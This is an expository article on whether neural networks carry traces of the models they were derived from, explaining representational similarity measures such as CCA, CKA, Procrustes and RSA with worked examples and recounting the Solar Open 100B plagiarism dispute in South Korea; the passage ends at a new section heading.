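# Do neural networks carry signatures of their lineage? Representational similarity, CKA and the comparison of models

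## What would count as a signature of a network's lineage?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the program does some task well. Developers rarely train a network from scratch. They usually alter the weights of an existing network, and may release the result under a new name without mentioning the old one. A network's lineage is the chain of models that supplied its weights. Researchers have tried to recover that chain from the finished network alone, often by looking at how it responds internally to a fixed set of inputs. Whether this works depends on which features a network keeps from its ancestors, and on whether networks with no common ancestor also share those features.

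### Weights, activations and representations

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple fixed function to that sum, such as the common one that turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have dozens of wide layers. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta used in many experiments on lineage, has 4,096 activations per layer at each position in a text.

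To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same *n* inputs, the probe set, and records the activations at some layer. This yields a matrix for each network, called the layer's representation, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) splits the comparison into two steps, extracting the representations and then scoring their similarity with some metric. In *REEF*, a method for tracing language models, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 200 items from TruthfulQA, a question-answering test. They mostly looked at layer 18, where the representation of Llama-2-7b is a matrix with 200 rows and 4,096 columns.

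### How one model comes from another

Training starts from random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights and the order of the training data, so running the same code on the same data with a different seed produces different initial and final weights. The long first stage of training, on a broad body of data, is called pretraining.

Developers can make a new model from an old one in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or whole layers to make the model smaller. Quantization stores each weight with less precision. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another.

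Unlike the other methods, distillation needs no access to the older model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, as Liu reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). If the charge is right, the laboratories took only Claude's answers, so their models do not descend from Claude under the definition above, though they may well resemble it.

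Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction precise in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They treat only the starting weights as random, and count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even when both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Two models are therefore related if they share an ancestor's weights.

One might want to know whether a suspect model is related to a particular older model, or which of several candidates it came from. Yu and Wang take up the second question in *Neural Lineage*, where the task is to pick out the parent from which a child model was fine-tuned, given a list of possible parents. Their detector picks the candidate with the highest matching probability. That is sensible when the parent is certainly on the list. When it might not be, one also needs a way to tell whether the highest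 score is high enough to indicate a relation, because some candidate will score highest even if none is related to the child.

### Why neurons cannot be matched by position

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so we can't compare two models' representations by matching neuron 1 of one model with neuron 1 of the other, and so on.

Take a layer with three neurons that feeds a single output through weights of 1, 2 and 3. Now build a second network by moving the third neuron to the front, along with all its incoming and outgoing connections. The outgoing weights become 3, 1 and 2. Here is what the two networks do with three inputs:

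| Input | Activations, first network | Activations, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 0, 5 | 5, 2, 0 | 17 |
| b | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 7 |
| c | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 4 | 11 |

For input a, the first network computes 1×2 + 2×0 + 3×5 = 17 and the second computes 3×5 + 1×2 + 2×0 = 17. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, even though none of the nine entries in the first matrix equals the entry in the same place in the second.

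The general statement is short. Let *G* be the matrix of weights into a layer, *D* the matrix of weights out of it, σ the fixed function that acts on each neuron separately, and π any reordering of the neurons, written as a permutation matrix. Then

$$D\pi^{\top}\,\sigma(\pi G x) = D\,\sigma(Gx),$$

because σ treats every neuron alike, so that reordering before it is the same as reordering after it, and $\pi^{\top}\pi$ is the identity. Zhu and colleagues give the corresponding result for the slightly more complicated layers in current language models. Three neurons have six possible orders. For 4,096 neurons the number of orders runs to about 13,000 digits.

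Standard ways of choosing the starting weights do not favour any of these orders, and neither do the usual training algorithms, so there is no reason to expect neuron 1 in one independently trained model to correspond to neuron 1 in another. A fine-tuned child, however, begins with its parent's neurons in its parent's order, and ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle them. The order is therefore a trace of ancestry, and a useful one if nobody has tampered with it. But somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the neurons without reducing its performance, and Zhang and colleagues count this among the evasions that a tracing method has to withstand.

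Reordering does not change the relation between rows. Multiplying the activations for a and b entry by entry and adding up the products gives 2 in both networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that tracing methods commonly use, relies on such products and gives a score from 0 to 1.

### Two requirements

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, set two requirements for a score that compares pairs of models to identify a model's source. The first is robustness, which means the score between parent and child should stay high after someone has fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or otherwise modified the child. The second is uniqueness, more often called specificity in statistics, which means the score should be low for unrelated models, even if they have the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections).

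It is easy to satisfy either one alone. Almost every large language model is a Transformer, the architecture that has dominated the field for years. That property survives any amount of fine-tuning, and it says nothing about ancestry because the unrelated models have it too. A checksum of the weight file goes wrong in the opposite direction. No unrelated model will share it, but changing a single weight destroys it. A signature has to be a measurable property that children inherit and unrelated models lack, and it has to arise without anyone's planting it. (A watermark, which a developer puts into a model on purpose before release, is a different thing, and it is no help with models that are already public.)

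To test a candidate signature, one chooses a threshold, labels every pair of networks that scores above it as related, and checks the labels on pairs whose history is known. The true positive rate is the share of related pairs labelled related, and the true negative rate is the share of unrelated pairs labelled unrelated. Poor robustness lowers the true positive rate, and poor specificity lowers the true negative rate. Raising the threshold improves the true negative rate at the expense of the true positive rate, unless the scores of related and unrelated pairs do not overlap, in which case some threshold labels every pair correctly.

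The true positive and true negative rates both matter, and a true negative rate that looks high can still be far too low. Suppose a test scores 95% on each and is used to compare one suspect model with a library containing its true parent and 1,000 unrelated models. The test will probably identify the parent, but it will also wrongly identify about 50 of the unrelated models. That makes it almost useless for supporting an accusation of copying, and public collections of models are much larger than this library.

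### What else makes two models alike

Specificity is hard because models that share no weights, and so no lineage, can still resemble each other if they learned from the same data, have the same architecture or do the same task. Language models tend to have much of this in common, since their developers draw on largely the same public text, use variants of one architecture and pretrain the models to predict the next piece of text.

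Tang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the likeness comes from architecture. They took seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, from families that include Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They ran 200 probe inputs through each model and scored every pair with a version of CKA that corrects for a known bias. The average score was 0.69. When they kept the seven architectures but replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46.

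So unrelated models score well above zero even before training, and training makes them more similar, a tendency known as convergence. Architecture does not account for all of the 0.46, because the networks all received the same inputs, and even a network with random weights tends to give similar activations to similar sentences. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of data and task on the rise from 0.46 to 0.69, because the pretrained models largely shared both.

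The strictest control would be a pair of models that share data, architecture and task and differ only in the random seed. If a measure gives such a pair a low score and gives a parent model and its descendant a high one, shared weights are almost the only explanation left. But pretraining a large language model twice to get a control is expensive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used models from other developers, such as Qwen, Baichuan and Mistral, as their unrelated models. These differ from Llama in several ways at once, so they are easier to distinguish from it than a model that differed only in its seed.

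### Why people ask, and the case of Solar Open 100B

According to Yu and Wang, a model's lineage matters to three groups: users want to know what biases and weaknesses it may have inherited, developers want evidence when someone has taken their work, and regulators want to hold somebody accountable. Open models usually come with licences, and Zhang and colleagues point to developers who claimed to have trained their own model when they had fine-tuned or merely wrapped someone else's. National policy is a more recent reason to trace lineage. Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* that nearly half of the models South Korean developers released in 2026 were built on Chinese technology.

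The best-documented recent dispute also comes from South Korea. The government was running a contest to develop a national AI model, which entrants had to build from scratch. One entrant, Upstage, released its model Solar Open 100B at the end of December 2025. Within days Seokhyun Ko, the head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, publicly alleged that it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

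Ko's main evidence came from the LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm is a step that rescales a layer's activations, and it has one adjustable multiplier per neuron, which normally starts at 1. Ko compared the two models' lists of multipliers by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the lengths of the two lists (as vectors), and which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The score was 0.989, where Ko expected about 0.38 from independent models, according to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026). (Another newspaper gives the score as 96.8%.)

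The 0.38 figure was the mistake. Upstage's chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, replied that Solar would also score about 99% against other models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. The multipliers in most models are positive and fairly close together, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation, and the score drops to −1.

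Kim also opened Upstage's training records at a public session on 2 January 2026, and Ko apologised the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Ko's company, Sionic AI, then recalculated the similarities in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and found a correlation of 0.01 between Solar and GLM-4.5-Air. Phi, an independent model from Microsoft, has a correlation of 0.02 with each of them, despite raw cosines of 0.99. For INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, both the correlation and the raw cosine with its parent are 1.00.

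A threshold of 0.9 on the raw cosine flags the one derived pair, but it also flags every unrelated pair, so Ko's measure was robust but had no specificity. A measure's null baseline is the score it gives to unrelated models. Ko assumed this baseline, though comparing a few other models would have revealed it. The corrected measure does separate the derived pair from the unrelated ones, but there was only one derived pair to test, and Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm alone cannot establish whether one model derives from another. Its comparison used about 190,000 of roughly 100 billion weights. It recommended REEF, which uses CKA scores, as a sturdier test.

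Upstage cleared Solar by publishing logs that outsiders do not normally see; no measurement had cleared it at the time. Soon afterwards, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the same contest, although it had scored well, because its model used pretrained weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the component that processes images. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that the ministry requires developers to reset the weights and train them anew. Upstage had defended itself by much the same rule, under which developers may borrow an architecture but not trained weights.

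A model's ancestry sometimes comes out by accident. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A developer found Kimi's name in an identifier returned by Cursor's servers, and Cursor confirmed the connection, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's further training. Without the identifier, tracing Composer 2 to Kimi would have required a signature that survived that further training.

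## How is the similarity of two representations measured?

A similarity measure takes the representations of two networks on the same probe set and returns a single number. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than thirty such measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Different measures can give very different scores to the same pair of networks. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score the same.

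Invariance helps a signature meet one requirement, robustness, because nobody can hide a model's origin with a change that the measure ignores. But it can make the other requirement, specificity, harder to meet, because two networks that differ only by such changes get the top score whether or not they are related.

Let *X* be the representation of one network, with *n* rows and *p*₁ columns, and *Y* that of another, with *n* rows and *p*₂ columns. Nearly all measures are invariant to reordering the columns. Many are also invariant to rotation, which here includes reflection and reordering. Rotation replaces *X* by *XQ*, where *Q* is a matrix with $Q^{\top}Q = I$. It mixes the neurons but preserves every distance and angle between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number. The most general of the usual transformations is an invertible linear map, which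 replaces *X* by *XA* for any invertible matrix *A*. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can change the distances between inputs.

There are few options between the narrow choice and the broad one. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure invariant both to rotation and to rescaling each neuron separately is invariant to every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.

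### One pair of networks, several scores

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Take four inputs, a, b, c and d, and two networks with two neurons each. Let *u* = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates a and b from c and d, and let *v* = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates a and c from b and d. The first network's neurons have activations 2*u* and *v*, and the second network's have *u* and 2*v*.

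| Input | First network (2*u*, *v*) | Second network (*u*, 2*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| b | 2, −1 | 1, −2 |
| c | −2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| d | −2, −1 | −1, −2 |

Both networks carry the same information, since halving one neuron's output and doubling the other's turns the first network into the second. They differ in which distinction is more prominent. Plotted as points, the inputs form the corners of a 4-by-2 rectangle in both networks, but a's closest neighbour is b in the first and c in the second.

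| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.8 |
| Representational similarity analysis, by ranks | Rotation, uniform scaling, anything else that preserves the order of the distances | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.47 |
| Overlap of single nearest neighbours | Anything that preserves each input's nearest neighbour | 0 |

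None of these scores is a mistake. They answer different questions about the two networks, and the formulas show which.

### Canonical correlation

CCA is a statistical technique from the 1930s. It looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the sums already found, and so on:

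$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,w_i'} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yw_i'), \qquad Xw_i \perp Xw_j,\;\; Yw_i' \perp Yw_j' \;\text{ for } j<i.$$

The usual score is the average of the ρ's or of their squares. If *Q*ₓ and *Q*ᵧ are sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of *X* and *Y* (after subtracting each column's mean), and *p*₁ is the smaller of the two widths, then

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\top} Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p_1},$$

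where the double bars with a subscript F denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, 2*u* correlates perfectly with *u*, and *v* with 2*v*, so both correlations are 1 and so is the score. The factors of 2 vanish because a correlation takes no account of scale.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep networks, and there is a good argument for it. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. If we replace *X* by *XA*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights *W* by $A^{-1}W$, the sums and the network's output stay the same. This suggests that a similarity measure should not depend on *A*.

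One reason is that CCA is sensitive to noise. It gives a pattern of activity that accounts for a millionth of the variance as much weight as the dominant one, and small disturbances can change the faint patterns completely. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA). It first finds each representation's principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, and keeps just enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then applies CCA to those components.

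The cutoff can greatly change the score. In the example, *u* accounts for 80% of the variance in the first network and *v* for 80% in the second. With a 99% cutoff, SVCCA keeps both patterns and gives a score of 1. With a 75% cutoff, it keeps only *u* from the first network and only *v* from the second, so the score is 0.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) avoids the cutoff by taking a weighted average of the correlations:

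$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i = Xw_i$ is the *i*-th weighted sum and $x_j$ is the *j*-th neuron's column of activations. A correlation counts for more if its weighted sum resembles what many neurons do. The weights come from *X* alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Both variants also give up some of the invariance that motivated CCA. According to Kornblith and colleagues, SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged, and PWCCA is not invariant even to rotation.

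### When neurons outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that no measure with CCA's full invariance can work when the probe set is small. Suppose that a measure *s* is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. Suppose also that *X* and *Y* both have *p* columns, with *p* at least *n*, and that both have rank *n*, which means that no input's row of activations is a weighted sum of the other rows. Then for every *Z*,

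$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

The measure cannot tell *X* from *Y*, whatever they contain.

The proof is simplest when *p* equals *n*. Then *X* and *Y* are square and invertible, so $A = X^{-1}Y$ is an invertible linear map with $XA = Y$. Since *s* is invariant to such maps, *X* and *Y* must get the same score. If there are more neurons than inputs, we add rows to both matrices to make them square, choosing the new rows so that the results are invertible, and the same argument applies. In other words, *n* independent neurons can produce any pattern over *n* inputs with suitable weights, so any representation can be turned into any other.

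This rules out plain CCA for many tests of lineage. Zhang and colleagues' method REEF, for example, compares language models on 200 inputs at a layer with 4,096 neurons. Centering reduces the 200 dimensions to 199, still far fewer than the number of neurons. Unless the activations were unusually degenerate, every canonical correlation would be 1 for two unrelated models as well as for a parent and its child.

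Using more inputs gets around the theorem. This is fairly easy with text, because each token (a word or piece of a word) can have its own row. In one experiment, Kornblith and colleagues obtained 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences this way. They also objected, more fundamentally, that training is itself sensitive to scale. For example, in a linear network, gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. An arbitrary linear map changes which directions those are, but a rotation does not. If the random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations also leaves the distribution of possible training runs the same.

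Scale is also consistent between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained two image classifiers of identical design from different random starts and found that their largest principal components were similar. They took this as a reason to keep scale in the measure, since they wanted separately trained networks to count as similar. For tracing lineage, however, unrelated networks should score lower than related ones. If independently trained networks share their largest patterns, a measure that emphasizes those patterns will raise the scores of unrelated pairs.

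### Centered kernel alignment, step by step

Centered kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues adapted from earlier work on kernel methods, measures whether inputs that are similar in one network's representation are also similar in the other's. It does not require matching neurons between the networks.

**Centering** subtracts from each neuron's activations their mean over the probe set. In matrix form, this replaces *X* by *HX*, where $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ and **1** is a column of *n* ones. The columns in the example already average zero, so centering doesn't change them. But if every activation in both networks were higher by 10, the final score without centering would be 0.995 instead of 0.47, because the common offset would dominate the score. The raw cosine between LayerNorm weights in the Solar dispute was misleading for the same reason.

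**Form the Gram matrices.** Compute $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. Each is an *n* by *n* table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of the network's responses to inputs *i* and *j*. For the example,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5&3&-3&-5\\ 3&5&-5&-3\\ -3&-5&5&3\\ -5&-3&3&5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 5&-3&3&-5\\ -3&5&-5&3\\ 3&-5&5&-3\\ -5&3&-3&5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

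In both networks, a and d are opposites (−5), but a and b are on the same side in the first (3) and on opposite sides in the second (−3). The tables have the same size even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. Rotating a representation doesn't change its table, because $XQ(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$.

**Compare the tables.** The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent, is

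$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

For centered data, the trace is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the example, each row contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the four rows add up to 128, and HSIC is 128/9.

**Normalize.** HSIC grows if one multiplies all the activations by a constant. Dividing by each table's HSIC with itself removes this dependence:

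$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

The squared entries in each row of *K* sum to 68, as do those in each row of *L*, so the total for each table is 272. The factors of 9 cancel, and CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between the two Gram matrices. CKA is the cosine of that angle when each centered table is written out as one long list of numbers.

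One can reach the same score from the neurons. The identity $\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ gives, for centered *X* and *Y*,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is, up to a constant, the covariance of one neuron from each network. In the example the matrix has 8 in both diagonal places and 0 elsewhere, and the squares of its entries again sum to 64 + 64 = 128. CKA therefore can't be negative, and it is 0 only if no neuron in one network is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other. With 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the Gram matrices are much smaller than $Y^{\top}X$, but with many thousands of inputs the neuron form takes less computation.

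The "kernel" in CKA is the function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Linear CKA uses the inner product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls towards zero as the distance between two inputs grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) repeats a mathematical explanation from earlier work, that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. An RBF score with a wide bandwidth therefore adds little information to the linear score.

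### CKA as a weighted CCA

CCA and CKA look unrelated in the forms above, but Kornblith and colleagues rewrote both in terms of the same ingredients. Any centered Gram matrix breaks down into perpendicular patterns over the inputs, its eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue proportional to the variance along that pattern. Write $u_X^i$ and $\lambda_X^i$ for the patterns and eigenvalues of *K*, and $u_Y^j$ and $\lambda_Y^j$ for those of *L*. Then

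$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2,$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

CCA and CKA both compare every pattern in one network with every pattern in the other. CCA counts all the comparisons equally, while CKA weights each by the variance in both networks. Linear regression, which measures how well *Y*'s neurons can predict *X*'s, weights the comparisons by the variance in *X* alone.

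In the example, both networks have the same two patterns, *u* and *v*, scaled to unit length. Their eigenvalues are 16 and 4 in the first network and 4 and 16 in the second. The patterns match perfectly, so CCA is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The CKA numerator is 16×4 + 4×16 = 128, but it would be 16×16 + 4×4 = 272 if the variances also matched.

CKA gives much more weight to patterns with high variance. A pattern with a tenth of the leading pattern's variance in both networks contributes a hundredth as much to the numerator. This makes CKA insensitive to noise in low-variance patterns, but a low-variance quirk that a child inherited from its parent would also barely affect the score. A high CKA score means that the networks share their few largest patterns, which may not be the ones that identify a parent.

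Variance also does not always reflect information. Suppose the second network in the example had 15 extra copies of its first neuron. The copies would add no information, but they would raise the variance of *u* enough to make *L* exactly four times *K*, and CKA would rise from 0.47 to 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that scaling or duplicating features reweights their contributions to CKA, so two networks that are equivalent in a weaker sense need not score 1.

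### Procrustes and representational similarity analysis

Two other measures share CKA's invariance to rotation and uniform scaling. The Procrustes approach rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*}\,.$$

The last term contains the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions). If one network has fewer neurons, one can pad its matrix with columns of zeros. The corresponding similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues list as normalized Bures similarity, is

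$$\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

In the example, the singular values are both 8 and the squared entries of each representation sum to 20, so the similarity is 16/20 = 0.8. The best rotation leaves the second network's representation as it is. A quarter turn would lay one rectangle exactly on top of the other, but it would put all four inputs at the wrong corners.

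Procrustes similarity is higher than CKA here because it multiplies standard deviations where CKA multiplies variances. It gives (4×2 + 2×4)/20, against CKA's (16×4 + 4×16)/272. Faint patterns therefore count for more in Procrustes, though still for less than in CCA. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, built a family of measures that runs between the two extremes. Before looking for the best rotation, they multiply each centered representation by

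$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha)(X^{\top}HX)^{-1/2}.$$

Setting α = 1 leaves the representations unchanged and gives Procrustes, while α = 0 equalizes the variance in all directions and gives a relative of CCA.

Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to compare large collections of networks, and for that they wanted true distances. A true distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if a child is close to its parent and the parent is close to the grandparent, the child can't be too far from the grandparent. Subtracting CKA from 1 does not give a true distance. For example, three networks could have one neuron each, with centered activation vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. CKA is then the squared cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0.75 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.25 for each pair of neighbours and 0.75 for the ends, which violates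 the triangle inequality because the two shorter distances add up to only 0.5. Using the angle whose cosine is the score does give a true distance, for both CKA and Procrustes similarity.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) use another remedy in *Centered Kernel Distance*, the straight-line distance between the centered Gram matrices. A further advantage is that the square of this distance can be estimated without bias from a sample of inputs and neurons, which they proved is impossible for CKA.

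Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions that respond to the same stimuli. It starts from a table of the dissimilarities between every two inputs in each network and then correlates the two tables. There are many versions, because one can choose both the dissimilarity and the correlation. A common choice for the first is the squared distance, which comes straight from the Gram matrix:

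$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

In the example, the squared distances from a to b, c and d are 4, 16 and 20 in the first network and 16, 4 and 20 in the second. RSA usually leaves out the diagonal, where each input's distance to itself is zero. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives a score of 0.5 for the remaining entries. The plain cosine between the tables gives 0.79.

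That second figure is too high because distances are never negative, so two tables of them have a positive cosine even when the networks have nothing in common. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives a case with three inputs and two neurons in which CKA is 0 and the uncentered cosine is about 1/3, and notes that this is the lowest cosine possible for three points in a plane. The paper also shows that centering both distance tables, by multiplying each by *H* on both sides, makes their cosine equal to linear CKA. The 0.79 then becomes 0.47. This version of RSA differs from CKA only in the centering step, so agreement between centered RSA and CKA is not independent confirmation of a result.

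### Neighbour overlap

All of the measures so far take account of every pair of inputs, including pairs that are far apart. Mutual k-nearest neighbours looks only at who is close to whom. For each input *i*, let $S_i$ be the set of the *k* other inputs closest to it in the first network, and $T_i$ the corresponding set in the second. One counts the inputs that appear in both sets, adds up the counts and divides by the largest total possible:

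$$s_{k\text{NN}} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert S_i \cap T_i\rvert}{nk}.$$

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines this score and CKA from the same Gram matrices, using the squared distances above to find the neighbours. Both scores start from the same information, but mutual k-nearest neighbours discards much more of it. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses, only the neighbours' identities matter, and their distances need not agree. Moving two clusters of inputs much further apart would not change the score if every input kept the same neighbours.

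Islam and colleagues illustrated the difference with two curved sheets, one rolled into a spiral and the other bent into an S. Points close together on one sheet are also close on the other, but the distances between distant points are quite different. CKA with a wide RBF kernel gave the pair a low score, while versions restricted to near neighbours detected the match.

The choice of *k* can determine the score. In the four-input example, a's nearest neighbour is b in one network and c in the other, and the nearest neighbours of the other three inputs also differ, so the score at *k* = 1 is 0. At *k* = 2, a's neighbours are b and c in both networks, and the score is 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that, in general, the score approaches 1 as *k* approaches the size of the set.

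Similarity scores are often low in practice and hard to interpret. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), an influential paper which argued that separately trained models come to represent the world alike, reported alignment that rose to only 0.16 out of a possible 1. It left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. It is more informative to compare the score with chance than with 1. Two random sets of *k* neighbours, drawn from *n* samples, overlap by *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 samples used in that work. A score of 0.16 is far above that, but most of the neighbours still differ.

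### What a CKA score means for decoding

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives the angles between tables of inner products a more concrete meaning in terms of decoding, the attempt to recover some property of the inputs from a network's activations.

Suppose that *z* is a list of target values, one for each input, such as 1 for a polite sentence and −1 for a rude one. A linear decoder tries to reproduce *z* with a weighted sum *Xw* of the neurons. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

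$$\frac{1}{n}z^{\top}Xw - \frac{1}{2}w^{\top}Gw,$$

which rewards agreement with the target and penalizes costly weights, with the matrix *G* setting the cost. If *G* is a multiple of the identity, large weights are expensive, and the decoded signal *Xw* is proportional to *Kz*. The second network's signal is proportional to *Lz* in the same way. The overlap between the two signals is their inner product, $z^{\top}KLz$. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have unit variance, it is proportional to $\operatorname{tr}(KL)$. That is the numerator of CKA, and dividing by each network's average overlap with itself gives CKA exactly.

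So CKA measures how closely the two networks' decoded signals agree, on average over all such targets, when large weights are penalized. In the example, the target (1, 0, 0, −1) singles out a and d. For this target, the first network's decoder produces a signal proportional to (5, 3, −3, −5), and the second's produces a signal proportional to (5, −3, 3, −5). The signals agree about a and d but give b and c opposite signs. Their cosine is 0.47, which happens to be the CKA score. For the target *u*, the two signals point in the same direction, but the first network's is four times as strong.

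CCA has a similar interpretation, but it penalizes the size of the decoded signal instead of the weights. The decoder can then amplify a faint pattern without an extra penalty. In the example, it can reproduce (1, 0, 0, −1) perfectly from either network, so the two are identical under CCA. Which measure is more appropriate depends on whether one cares about everything a later layer could extract from the activations or only what it could extract easily.

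Harvey and colleagues also showed that, with suitable scaling, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoded signals are close on average. But the signals can be close on average even when the Procrustes distance is large, especially if the difference between the two Gram matrices is spread over many dimensions. Procrustes is the stricter measure in this sense, even though its similarity score in the example (0.8) is higher than CKA's. Scores from different measures are not on a common scale, so a threshold chosen for one does not carry over to another.

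The decoding interpretation depends on which targets enter the average. If target values are uncorrelated, two nearly identical sentences are as likely to get opposite labels as two unrelated ones, which is true of few real tasks. Harvey and colleagues suggest that one could use a fixed set of meaningful targets instead. But two unrelated models that have both learned to distinguish polite sentences from rude ones should also yield similar signals for politeness. Agreement on that target would therefore be weak evidence of shared weights, even if it were measured precisely.

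## How do researchers check that a similarity measure works?

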